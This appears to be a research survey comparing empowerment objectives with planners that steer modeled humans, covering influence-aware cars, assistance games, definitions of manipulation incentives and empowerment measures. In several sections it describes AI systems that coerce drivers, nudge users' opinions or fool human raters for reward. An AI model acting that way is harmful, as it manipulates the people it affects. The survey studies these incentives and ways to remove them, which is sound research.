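# Human empowerment objectives as an alternative to steering modeled humans

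## What does it mean for a machine to steer the people it models, and what is the alternative?

A human empowerment objective rewards a machine, such as a robot, a car or a software assistant, when the people around it keep or gain the ability to affect what happens next, whatever they use that ability for. Researchers have proposed such objectives as an alternative to steering, a more familiar design in which a machine predicts how people will react to each action it could take and picks the one that should draw the most useful reaction.

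A lane change illustrates most of the ideas. An automated car has to move into the left lane, where a human driver is close behind. The car can wait for her to pass and then move in after her, or it can move over at once into a tight gap, which would make her brake.

The state of this scene is everything about it that affects what happens next, including the two cars' positions, headings and speeds and the location of the lane lines. An action is what the car or the driver does at one moment, here a steering angle and an amount of acceleration or braking. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, usually by giving each possible action a probability. The human policy is the rule the driver follows, even if she could never write it down. The horizon is how far ahead the car's planning software considers consequences. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018)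 simulated almost exactly this merge with a horizon of ten steps of 0.1 seconds each. In one run, a car that considered only its own objective merged with a small gap, and the simulated driver braked to let it in. The software could plan on that because it contained a human model, which predicts what the driver will do given the state and the car's own actions.

### How a car comes to plan around a driver's reaction

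Older planners for automated cars predicted where each human driver was heading and kept out of the way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) objected that this makes cars defensive and hard to read. The older approach also ignores that a driver's path depends on what the automated car does. Their influence-aware planner models that dependence, and Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in full.

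The method starts with a reward function for the driver, a formula that scores a stretch of driving by how well it suits the driver. Sadigh recorded people driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. The reward is a weighted sum of features that Sadigh chose by hand, such as distance from the road's edges, distance from other cars, and speed. Sadigh assumed that people drive almost optimally, so that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward, and looked for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

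With that reward, the planner can compute what the driver would do to serve her own interests if she knew the car's plan in advance, for any plan the car might follow. The two are strictly in a game, since she can try to influence the car as well. Sadigh leaves out her influence on the car, partly because solving the game takes too much computation and partly because people don't solve games in everyday traffic. The modeled driver is a follower who takes the car's plan as given and responds to it. Sadigh justifies this simplification by arguing that a person can roughly predict where a car is going over a short horizon, but concedes that the simplification would not work well in adversarial situations.

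The planner then searches for the plan that scores best for the car, given the driver's predicted response. It calculates how a slight change to the car's path would change her best response, and how that would in turn affect the car's score, then adjusts the plan to raise the score. Control engineers call a system underactuated when the controller can move some of its parts only indirectly, and in this formulation the driver is one of those parts. The car carries out only the first step of the chosen plan and then plans again.

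In a poster about the work, Sadigh and colleagues compare the lane change under two models of the human driver. When the model treats her as a moving obstacle, the car hangs back and merges behind her. When the model accounts for her response to the car, the car merges ahead of her and relies on her braking.

The car also used other maneuvers that nobody had programmed. It blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection so that a driver would go first. These maneuvers were emergent only in a limited sense. The optimizer found them, but the researchers had added a term to the car's reward for the effect they wanted on the driver, such as a penalty on the square of her speed to slow her down. Merging ahead is more telling because it also appears when the car is rewarded only for reaching its own destination quickly. The plan then relies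 on affecting the driver even though the reward has no term for that effect.

Sadigh tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a two-dimensional simulator. In the comparison condition, the car was rewarded only for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. When the reward included the extra term, people drove more slowly after the car cut in, moved left or right in whichever direction the term rewarded, and more often crossed the intersection first (p < 0.001 in every comparison). Their paths did not exactly match the modeled driver's. A test of ten people in a simple simulator, each meeting one automated car, is weak evidence about real traffic, but the results suggest that a crude human model, with one set of weights for everybody, is already good enough to move people in a chosen direction.

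In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) later added probing, in which the car acts on a driver to learn her driving style or whether she is paying attention. In the lane scene, it would nudge towards her lane and watch whether she reacts. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) combines probing with influencing. A simulated car first finds out how fast the driver behind would like to go, and if that speed exceeds a cutoff (23 meters per second in the simulation), it brakes and blocks her until she changes lanes. The word "manipulate" comes from this literature. According to *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), optimizing the automated car's reward can implicitly manipulate what the human-driven car does.

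Sun and colleagues noticed a side effect of this progress. A selfish reward did little damage while cars simply yielded to whatever they predicted. Once planners could exploit people's reactions, cars with the same kind of reward cut people off and inched forward at intersections to go first. The researchers addressed this by penalizing the car for the inconvenience it causes. More generally, the choice of objective matters more as prediction improves.

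### Helping people by working out what they want

The merging car and the driver have different goals. An assistant is supposed to share the person's goals, but it usually doesn't know what they are. The standard formal treatment is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, where only the human knows what the reward depends on. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without the rules requiring either. The robot's task is essentially goal inference, which means working out what the person wants from what she does in order to help her get it.

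*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a large problem. The assistant helps someone build a house in the block-building game Minecraft without seeing the design, which could be any of more than 10^400 structures. It watches the person outline a foundation and digs out the rest. If it builds the walls too tall and the person breaks one block, it removes the others at that height. A simulated builder placed or broke about 200 blocks when working alone and 158 with the assistant, which completed roughly 27 percent of the structure. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant.

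Laidlaw and colleagues present the assistance game as a fix for a known fault in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots. That method trains a system to produce answers that human raters approve, so the system can get higher ratings by fooling them. In an assistance game, the score depends on the person's actual goal, so giving her a false impression does not raise the score. Changing her mind does not raise it either, but only because the mathematics fixes her goal at the start.

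The weak point is the inference. When the driver in the lane scene eases off the accelerator, a helpful car has to estimate how likely that would be if she meant to let it in and how likely if she didn't. Those probabilities come from the human model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the entire policy it attributes to the person. If drivers in the model ease off only to yield, but this one eased off because she is looking at her phone, the car will confidently and wrongly conclude that she is letting it in.

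In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) identify two ways that inferring a person's goal can fail. People may not act in the roughly rational way the model assumes, or their true goal may be missing from the list the robot considers. They simulated a person hemmed in by heavy blocks that only the robot could move. When the robot inferred the wrong goal, it sometimes put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. She then waited beside the block, and because her waiting gave the robot no new information, both stayed stuck.

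Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the human models in earlier assistance games, built from planning or reinforcement learning, can differ a good deal from real behavior. They got their best results from a model that combined imitation of recorded players with search. This human model is better, but the assistant still depends on it.

### What counts as a manipulation incentive

Steering people is not always manipulation. Human drivers edge over to get others to make room, and few people would call that manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed competing definitions of manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and found that they vary along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

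A system is said to have an incentive for a behavior if the behavior raises the reward it receives in training. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this idea precise with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their example is a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks. The program has an incentive to control her opinions if its choice of posts would still affect its reward when it could do so only through her opinions. This incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows leads from the program's choice, through her opinions, to its reward.

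To break such a chain, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's initial preferences. The program then gains nothing by changing her opinions, but it still gains by finding posts she likes. This works only if the predictions describe the user as she was at the start, unaffected by earlier posts.

In the lane scene, the car's plan affects the driver's braking, which affects the car's progress. A reward based only on progress and safety therefore gives the car an incentive to influence what she does. The same causal chain existed for older planners, but they didn't exploit it because, in their human model, nothing the car did affected the driver. Carroll and colleagues call this hiding an incentive, meaning that the software optimizes using a false causal model. To remove an incentive, designers have to change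 what the machine can affect or what it is rewarded for.

An objective has a manipulation incentive if the machine scores higher when it changes what a person believes, wants or chooses. This definition is broad enough to include a program, mentioned by Carroll and colleagues, that picks the order of math exercises. The program has an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless without that incentive. A designer who finds a manipulation incentive knows where to look, but not yet whether anything objectionable is going on. The diagrams of Everitt and colleagues also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

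An incentive is also different from an intention. A system may never act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, or because it learned some other strategy. The objective can also reward two strategies equally. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that gets the maximum score whether it matches a viewer's taste or shows her something addictive.

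They propose that a system intends an outcome of its action if some other action would serve the system just as well were that outcome guaranteed. Suppose the automated car edges towards the line, waits for the driver to brake, and then goes. If she were certain to brake anyway, the car would have no reason to edge forward, so it intended the braking. Now suppose the car enters a gap that its planner rates as ample, and the driver brakes because the car startled her. The car's plan would be the same if her braking were guaranteed, so the braking is a side effect. Ward and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, after instructing it to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned bananas but kept hinting when the user mentioned apples.

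Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It is a rough indicator of manipulation, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises the case of guilt trips, which manipulate people openly. Judging harm requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise. This is fairly easy for the driver, who would have kept her own speed, but much harder for someone reading a news feed, whose beliefs would have changed anyway, perhaps for the better.

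How far ahead a machine plans also affects how it can steer people. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender cannot addict a user in a single step, but one that plans over many steps could do so gradually. A car that plans one second ahead can make a driver brake, but it doesn't plan far enough ahead to benefit from teaching her, over a month of commuting, that automated cars never give way.

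### Scoring the options and leaving the choice

By Carroll and colleagues' standards, the tight merge looks more like coercion than manipulation. Following the philosophical literature, they describe coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. The driver can see what the car is doing, and she brakes because no other choice is safe.

An objective could instead score the options the car leaves the driver, regardless of which one she picks. If the car enters with a small gap, she can do little but brake. With a larger gap, she can hold her speed, slow down or change lanes, so that plan scores higher. Its score doesn't depend on whether she is patient or furious.

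Du and colleagues built assistants on this principle. They illustrate it with a robot that operates four doors for a person whose destination it doesn't know. A robot that relies on goal inference guesses door B when she wants C. Their robot opens both. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for her to get through, or D, which leads to the same place as C, because neither would increase the number of different outcomes she can bring about. The technical measure is empowerment, roughly the most information a person's actions can carry about the state that follows.

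Such an assistant still needs a model of the human, but a simpler one. In the simulation with the heavy blocks, Du and colleagues gave it no knowledge of the person's goal or policy and assumed only that she could step onto any free square next to her. The assistant can still be wrong about what she is able to do, but it doesn't guess what she will do or why. Its help is less specific to her goal as a result, and they found goal inference preferable when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

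On a diagram like those of Everitt and colleagues, the chain now runs from the car's plan, through the options open to the driver, to the score. Her choice among those options is not part of the chain, so getting her to prefer braking does not raise the car's score. This holds only for a single step and an objective with nothing else in it, and practical designs seldom meet both conditions. Du and colleagues add empowerment as a weighted term to whatever reward the machine already had. A merging car's existing reward includes its own progress, so the car can still gain by getting the driver to brake, and the weight determines whether progress or empowerment takes priority. Her choice also matters over a longer horizon, because what she does now changes the state in which the software will next count her options. A car that adds up her options over many steps can therefore gain by influencing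 what she does in the first one.

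## How can a person's options be measured?

To reward a car for leaving a driver options, its designers must measure how many she has. Most of this research starts from a measure called empowerment, which depends on how many different outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Counting the actions available to her would not measure this. A driver stuck in deep snow can press the pedals and turn the wheel in many combinations, but the car stays where it is. On ice, the same turn of the wheel might take her into either lane, so she can't reliably choose between them.

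### A drive for a single agent

Empowerment began as a theory of what animals and robots might want for themselves. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a quantity that any organism could use to judge its situation, whatever its body or surroundings. Evolution corrects mistakes largely through death, which gives sparse feedback, so a general sense of which situations are good could help an animal survive before it evolved more specific drives. Many specific drives can also be understood as ways to gain options. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello follow the same principle when they try to keep as many legal moves as possible.

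Their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), gives two simple cases. An agent has no control if it has a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result. It has two options if it can reliably produce either of two results and tell them apart.

Each agent in this early work measured its own options and moved to where it would have more, without trying to help anyone else. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, tried this on a cart with a pole hinged to its top, a standard control problem, without telling the controller to keep the pole upright. Salge and Polani (2017) note in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that controllers that maximize empowerment have since balanced single and double pendulums and steadied a bicycle, because the balanced position gives them the most control over what follows.

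In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues measure what an agent could do and disregard what it actually does. They compare this to taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. This choice later proved important because it lets a machine compute the measure for a person without a human policy.

### Information, channels and the formula

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits and calls the amount entropy, written H. Someone guessing which of two equally likely outcomes occurred faces one bit of uncertainty, which a single yes-or-no question would settle. Four equally likely outcomes give two bits, and k give log2 k. Unequal odds lower the entropy because the guesser can choose the most likely outcome.

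Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If A is the driver's action and S′ is the state that follows, then

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows what she did, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once they know. If her actions make no difference to the outcome, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

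It is also zero if she always brakes and braking always works, since the outcome was never in doubt. Yet the other lane may have been free the whole time. To capture what she could have done, Klyubin and colleagues turned to channel capacity. A channel is anything that turns a sent signal into a received one, perhaps with errors. Its capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the signals can achieve. They treated an agent's actions as the signal it sends and its later perception as the signal it receives. The empowerment of someone in state s is therefore

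E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where p(a) assigns a probability to each available action, and the maximum runs over every possible assignment.

Suppose the driver in the lane scene can hold her speed, slow down or change lanes, and each maneuver always works. Knowing her action then leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals H(S′). This is highest when the three outcomes are equally likely, which makes her empowerment log2 3, or 1.585 bits. If the automated car blocks the next lane, two outcomes remain and her empowerment is 1 bit. If the road is also wet, and each of her two remaining maneuvers turns into the other one time in ten, knowing her action leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty and her empowerment falls to 0.531 bits. If the maneuvers went wrong half the time, her empowerment would be zero, although both outcomes would still be possible.

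The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used only in the calculation, and nobody has to act according to them. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent near a cliff. It may prefer a spot from which it could jump, but it won't jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom.

Because the measure is logarithmic, giving a second option to someone who has one adds a full bit, while giving a hundred-and-first option to someone who has a hundred adds about 0.014 bits. A machine that maximizes the total across people will tend to help those with the fewest options, if helping each person takes the same effort.

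### Choices hidden in the definition

The formula extends to sequences of actions. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the agent is on an infinite grid and can stay put or move to one of four neighboring squares. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. An immovable box nearby blocks some paths and lowers the figure to as little as 5.86. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79, because the agent also controls where the box ends up.

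Empowerment counts outcomes as different only if the person, as the designer models her, can perceive the difference. Salge and Polani point out that the abilities a robot will protect therefore depend on which sensors the model gives her. If a car's software describes the driver's future only by her position on the road, for example, leaving her a clear view past a truck does not raise her measured empowerment.

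Empowerment also depends on the horizon. On an open grid, it grows slowly as the horizon lengthens, then jumps when the horizon reaches something the agent can use, such as a box. Anything beyond the horizon has no effect on the score. Salge and Polani call this a critical limitation and compare it with lawmaking, where environmental rules restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later. A robot with a short horizon would count the restriction but not the damage it prevents.

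The standard formula also assumes that a person chooses a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without responding to what happens. A real driver watches the road and adapts, so she may have options that no fixed sequence captures, such as taking whichever gap opens.

### Turning the measure towards other people

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a computer-controlled character designed to support the player of a dungeon game without being given the player's goal. Before each move, the companion estimates three quantities two steps ahead and adds them using fixed weights found by experiment: the player's empowerment (0.5), its own empowerment (0.2), and its influence on what the player will perceive (0.3).

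This sum produced sensible behavior. A dead player has zero empowerment, so the companion shot enemies that were about to kill the player. It avoided squares where it would be in the player's way. A narrow corridor leaves the companion few places to go, so it followed the player through one only because of the third term.

The companion also avoided the player's line of fire, because it had no human policy and treated every move the player could make as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by removing from its predictions any player action likely to leave the companion with no empowerment. They call this trust, but it is also a small human model, which they had to add to make the companion behave like a companion.

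The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined three laws that require a robot to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Robots can't apply these laws directly because words like "harm" are too vague, so Salge and Polani proposed three quantities for a robot to maximize instead. The first, which replaces the law against harm, is the person's empowerment. The second, which replaces obedience, is the information that the person's actions carry to the robot's sensors. Maximizing it rewards the robot for staying where she can affect it and for responding to her consistently. The third, which replaces self-protection, is the robot's own empowerment.

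This last quantity measures influence in the opposite direction from the companion's third term, which rewarded the companion for having more influence over what the player perceived. Salge and Polani generally prefer this last quantity because control over a shared part of the world is limited, and they don't want to give a robot an incentive to take it from a person.

One of their simulations shows how the first quantity works. A laser beam stops a person from crossing a room but doesn't harm a robot, which can block the beam with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and low when the robot is right beside her and in her way. When the robot is far away, small changes in its position don't change her empowerment, so the robot can't use the score to choose where to move. The beam affects her empowerment only when she is near enough to cross it within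 the time horizon.

To run such a calculation, the robot has to recognize the person, list what she can do, model what she can perceive and predict the effects of her actions. The robot's ignorance distorts the result because, as Salge and Polani explain, the measure doesn't distinguish unpredictability in the world from errors in the robot's model. A robot that hasn't learned what a person can do with a tool will therefore undervalue leaving it within her reach.

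The mathematics also doesn't make the machine benevolent, since a machine can minimize a person's empowerment as well as maximize it. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius created adversaries by having game characters minimize the player's empowerment.

### Other measures and what they miss

Other researchers have replaced empowerment with quantities that are easier to estimate or closer to how people behave. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under her current policy, with no maximization. The later state comes from a random future moment, with nearer moments more likely. The assistant adds up the scores over time, giving less weight to later ones.

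The practical reason for the change is that an assistant can observe how a person behaves but not how she would behave at her most capable. The paper also presents the change as an advantage, since the assistant concentrates on states that she tends to seek. The drawback is that the measure ignores options she doesn't use. If the driver never changes lanes, blocking the next lane doesn't lower her effective empowerment. Because the score depends on her policy, the assistant can also raise it by changing how she behaves, even if her options stay the same.

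Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, propose three measures of what they call choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of states a person could be in after a given number of steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, so it also reflects how likely each possibility is.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of her next action. It equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads to a different state and nothing goes wrong.

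Entropic choice equals effective empowerment when a person's actions fully determine the outcome. Otherwise, it also counts randomness in the outcome as choice, because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains after the person acts. The problem with immediate choice is that it gives a score of zero both to a driver who can only brake and to one who has other options but is certain that she wants to brake.

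The measures can differ widely, as in the wet-road example. Suppose the driver tries to brake nine times out of ten and otherwise tries to hold her speed, and each maneuver still turns into the other one time in ten. Her discrete choice is 2 states. Her empowerment is 0.531 bits, her entropic choice 0.680, her immediate choice 0.469 and her effective empowerment 0.211. If the road freezes and her maneuvers work only half the time, her entropic choice rises to 1 bit, while her empowerment and effective empowerment fall to zero.

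Du and colleagues needed a score that could be computed fast enough for training with real people, so they used a cruder measure. Their program simulates random actions from the current state and uses the variance of the final states to measure how widely they are spread. They acknowledge that this proxy assumes that noise is about the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions.

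Variance also depends on the distance between reachable places, while empowerment doesn't. If a person can end up one meter to the left, one meter to the right or where she started, the variance is 0.67 square meters. If she can reach only two places, five meters to either side, it is 25. The proxy gives the second situation a much higher score, although it leaves her fewer options. In the simulation with heavy blocks, replacing a count of reachable states with the variance barely changed how often the simulated person reached her goal (99 percent instead of 100 when she started in a corner), but it raised her average number of steps from 5.24 to 8.79. The less accurate score occasionally led the robot to block the goal.

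### What happened when helpers maximized choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their measures only on simulated agents. One agent, the leader, had a goal. A helper, which never learned the goal, was rewarded for how much choice the leader had. They justify this with a mathematical result about optimal behavior. If one action opens up everything another does and more, it is the better action for most possible goals. But it may not be better for a particular goal, as one of their own tests showed.

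In the first test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the helper only had to keep clear. When the helper looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future, it held the door open in the first test and stayed out of the way in the second. With a short horizon and the same weight on the future, it blocked the mouth of the corridor because the dead end offered few options, even though the leader wanted to go there. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behavior throughout.

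The researchers also ran Du and colleagues' published program. It opened the door with horizons of two to five steps and kept out of the corridor with horizons of one or two, so only a horizon of two worked in both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the program's score mixed the helper's own options with the leader's. A designer who didn't know the person's goal would have had no obvious reason to choose a horizon of two.

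The larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded a leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because choice gives feedback at every step, whereas being caught is rare. In a further test, which didn't involve movement, a helper distributed three kinds of resource between two consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 7 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent under random distribution and 8 percent when the helper had trained on their actual preferences.

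These results are encouraging, but the strongest results for immediate choice come from tests with a perfect human model. In foraging and tag, the researchers computed the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy to keep estimation errors out of the comparison. A helper for real people would have to estimate each person's policy from their behavior.

### Computing the numbers

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is the standard way to compute empowerment for small problems. It starts by giving every action the same probability and calculates how much each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome. It then shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most, and repeats until no shift adds information.

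Suppose the driver can brake lightly, moderately or hard, or hold her speed, and the software treats all braking as one outcome. If all four actions are equally likely, she slows down three times in four, and her actions carry 0.811 bits of information about the outcome. Holding her speed produces the less common outcome, so the algorithm raises its probability to one half and lowers each kind of braking to one sixth. The two outcomes are now equally likely, and the information reaches its maximum of 1 bit. One round is enough here, but noisy problems usually take many.

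The algorithm needs the probability of every end state for every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. A driver with three possible actions every tenth of a second has 59,049 possible sequences in one second and about 5 × 10^47 in ten. Steering angles and positions also vary continuously, so the possible actions and outcomes can't all be listed even for a single step.

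Salge and Polani describe several shortcuts. A program can keep only the sequences of actions that lead to the most distinct results and build longer ones from those. It can also sample sequences at random, but this works well only when states are discrete, actions have predictable effects and the possible futures don't spread too widely. For continuous systems, it can treat the effects of actions as roughly linear with bell-shaped noise, which makes the capacity much easier to calculate. Neural networks can also learn an approximation, in some cases without an explicit model of the world. Du and colleagues judged the existing methods for continuous problems too slow for training with people, so they used variance instead.

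Neural networks can learn to estimate effective empowerment from examples. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains them to distinguish the state that followed a given moment from states that followed other moments. One network receives the person's action as input and another doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates how much knowing her action helps predict the future, and its average is the mutual information, up to a constant that doesn't affect which assistant policy is best. The method doesn't need a list of everything she could do, but it requires observing her actions, which can be hard outside a simulation.

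In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also wanted to measure effective empowerment, but their assistant had no access to the user's policy. They assumed that the user picks every action with equal probability, and estimated the mutual information from simulated futures. They describe the result as a lower bound on true effective empowerment, arguing that a uniform policy maximizes the entropy of the user's actions.

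That isn't correct. The information under uniformly random actions is a lower bound on capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including the uniform one. But effective empowerment can be higher or lower than this figure. In the example with three kinds of braking, the uniform figure is 0.811 bits, while effective empowerment is 1 bit for a driver who holds her speed half the time and zero for one who always brakes. Yang and colleagues compare the same estimate across different assistants, so those comparisons don't depend on the claim. But anyone who read the figure as a guaranteed minimum could greatly overestimate the influence of a person with fixed habits.

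### How much a machine must know about the person

Several of these measures need only a list of what a person can do and perceive, but even that list can be wrong. If it includes maneuvers that only a racing driver could manage, the car will count options the person doesn't have. Goal-attainment power, a more recent measure, accounts for such limits.

Over a longer horizon, a machine also has to predict what the person will do, because her actions affect which state it scores next. The game companion did this with explicit assumptions about the player's moves. Du and colleagues made the person's behavior part of the environment their assistant learned from, so her moves shaped its training even though the formula for empowerment doesn't include her policy. The table below covers only what a machine needs to score a single state, besides knowledge of how the world responds to actions.

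| Measure | What it scores | Information needed about the person | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The most information her actions could carry about later states | Available actions only | Whether she would ever use the options |
| Information under random actions | The information her actions would carry if she chose uniformly at random | Available actions only | Her habits, and better ways of using her actions |
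| Variance of end states | How widely random actions spread her future states | Available actions only | How many outcomes are distinct, and whether she controls them |
| Discrete choice | The number of states she could reach | Available actions, or samples of behavior | How likely each state is, and whether she controls it |
| Entropic choice | The uncertainty about her future state | Samples of behavior | The difference between choice and chance |
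| Effective empowerment | The information her actions carry as she behaves now | Samples of behavior, including her actions | Options she has but doesn't use |
| Immediate choice | The uncertainty about her next action | A full policy, or an estimate of it | Later steps, and the difference between being decided and being stuck |

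## Do assistants trained to increase people's options help them?

Du and colleagues had twenty players try to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a copilot program, in what they believe was the first test of this kind of assistance with real people. On average, players landed successfully in 33 percent of games when the copilot's reward included a measure of their options, and in 17 percent when it didn't. Later researchers have found better ways to estimate this measure, but they have tested them mostly on simulated people.

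The method, called AvE for "assistance via empowerment", adds one term to whatever reward the assistant already has:

R = R_original + c · E_human.

R_original covers matters that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in the current state, and c is a weight that the designer chooses. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the assistant to maximize this combined reward over time.

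### Freeing a trapped person

The simulation with heavy blocks compared this reward with goal inference. In each trial, blocks trapped the simulated person, either in the center of a grid with one on each of her four sides or in a corner behind two. She headed straight for her goal whenever she could. The robot could see her and the blocks but not the goal, and it could push a block to any free adjacent square. To estimate her empowerment, the program sampled 1,000 random futures and took the logarithm of the number of distinct positions in which she and the blocks ended up.

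The goal-inference robot assigned a probability to each goal on a list and updated it after each of her moves. The short list had two squares, and the long list had every square. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals in each condition and counted a trial as a failure if she hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

| Robot | Center: success | Center: average steps | Corner: success | Corner: average steps |
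|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, short list including the goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, short list without the goal | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, long list | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Variance in place of empowerment | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Robot that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

The averages leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for the long list cover only the half of trials that succeeded. It is fairer to compare the empowerment robot with the goal-inference robot that had a short, correct list, since both always succeeded from the center. The person needed almost twice as many steps with the empowerment robot (4.8 against 2.57), because it doesn't guess which way she is heading and may clear the wrong side first.

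The failures happened partly because the simulated person was designed without any way to point or complain when the robot put a block on her goal, so one wrong guess could end the trial. The researchers note that switching to the empowerment reward at that moment would have led the robot to move the block off the goal, because that gives her another square to step onto. They suggest combining the two methods.

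Since then, Laidlaw and colleagues have shown that an assistant can infer a person's goal even when there are very many possible goals. Their Minecraft assistant can handle an enormous number of possible houses because it doesn't list them. Instead, a neural network predicts how likely each of ten block types is to belong at each position in the building area. Wrong guesses also do little harm, because the assistant learns from the person's corrections. Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate that helper.

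The length of the list of possible goals therefore matters less than the block simulation suggests, if the goals share a structure the assistant can learn and people can correct the assistant. Goals missing from the list are harder to deal with. The Minecraft assistant learned from a collection of houses, so it would presumably be less useful to someone building a bridge.

### A copilot for a difficult landing

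The study with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. The copilot shares the player's controls and replaces the player's command only when it estimates that another command would be better by more than a set margin.

The copilot was rewarded for landing between the flags, but its inputs included the craft's motion and the player's last 20 commands, not the flags' location. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues pointed out that the copilot could infer the landing site from those commands, so the experiment seems to combine goal inference with empowerment. The comparison copilot had the same landing reward and the same memory, and lacked only the empowerment term. The experiment therefore measures what that term adds to a copilot already learning to infer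 where the player wants to land.

Before recruiting players, the researchers trained copilots with four flawed artificial pilots. The table shows the percentage of successful landings for each pilot with the best of the trained copilots. Selecting the best copilot after seeing the results makes both types of copilot look somewhat better than they would if it had been chosen in advance.

| Artificial pilot | Alone | Ordinary copilot | Copilot with empowerment |
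|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong command 30 percent of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Repeats its last command 85 percent of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |

The empowerment term helped most with the pilot that made random mistakes, probably because a slow, steady craft leaves more time to recover from a wrong command. It made no real difference to the pilot that repeated itself.

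Each of the 20 players practiced for 25 games and then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied the order so that players' growing skill wouldn't favor either one. Both copilots had trained for 500 games with the pilot that repeats itself, and they kept learning as the person played. The difference between 33 and 17 percent was large compared with the variation between players (standard deviations of 7 and 9 percentage points, p < 0.0001).

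This is good evidence that the empowerment term improved the copilot. But the study didn't compare either copilot with unaided play, so it doesn't show whether people land more often with the copilot than without one. The ordinary copilot made one of the artificial pilots worse, so we can't assume a copilot helps. Another reviewer doubted that 50 games were enough for the copilots to learn anything from the players, and the paper doesn't compare the copilots before and after those games.

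### Better results, but not clearly more control

After the games, the players rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about each copilot. Seven of the statements concerned control and performance. Among seven differences tested at once, one may look significant by luck, so Du and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

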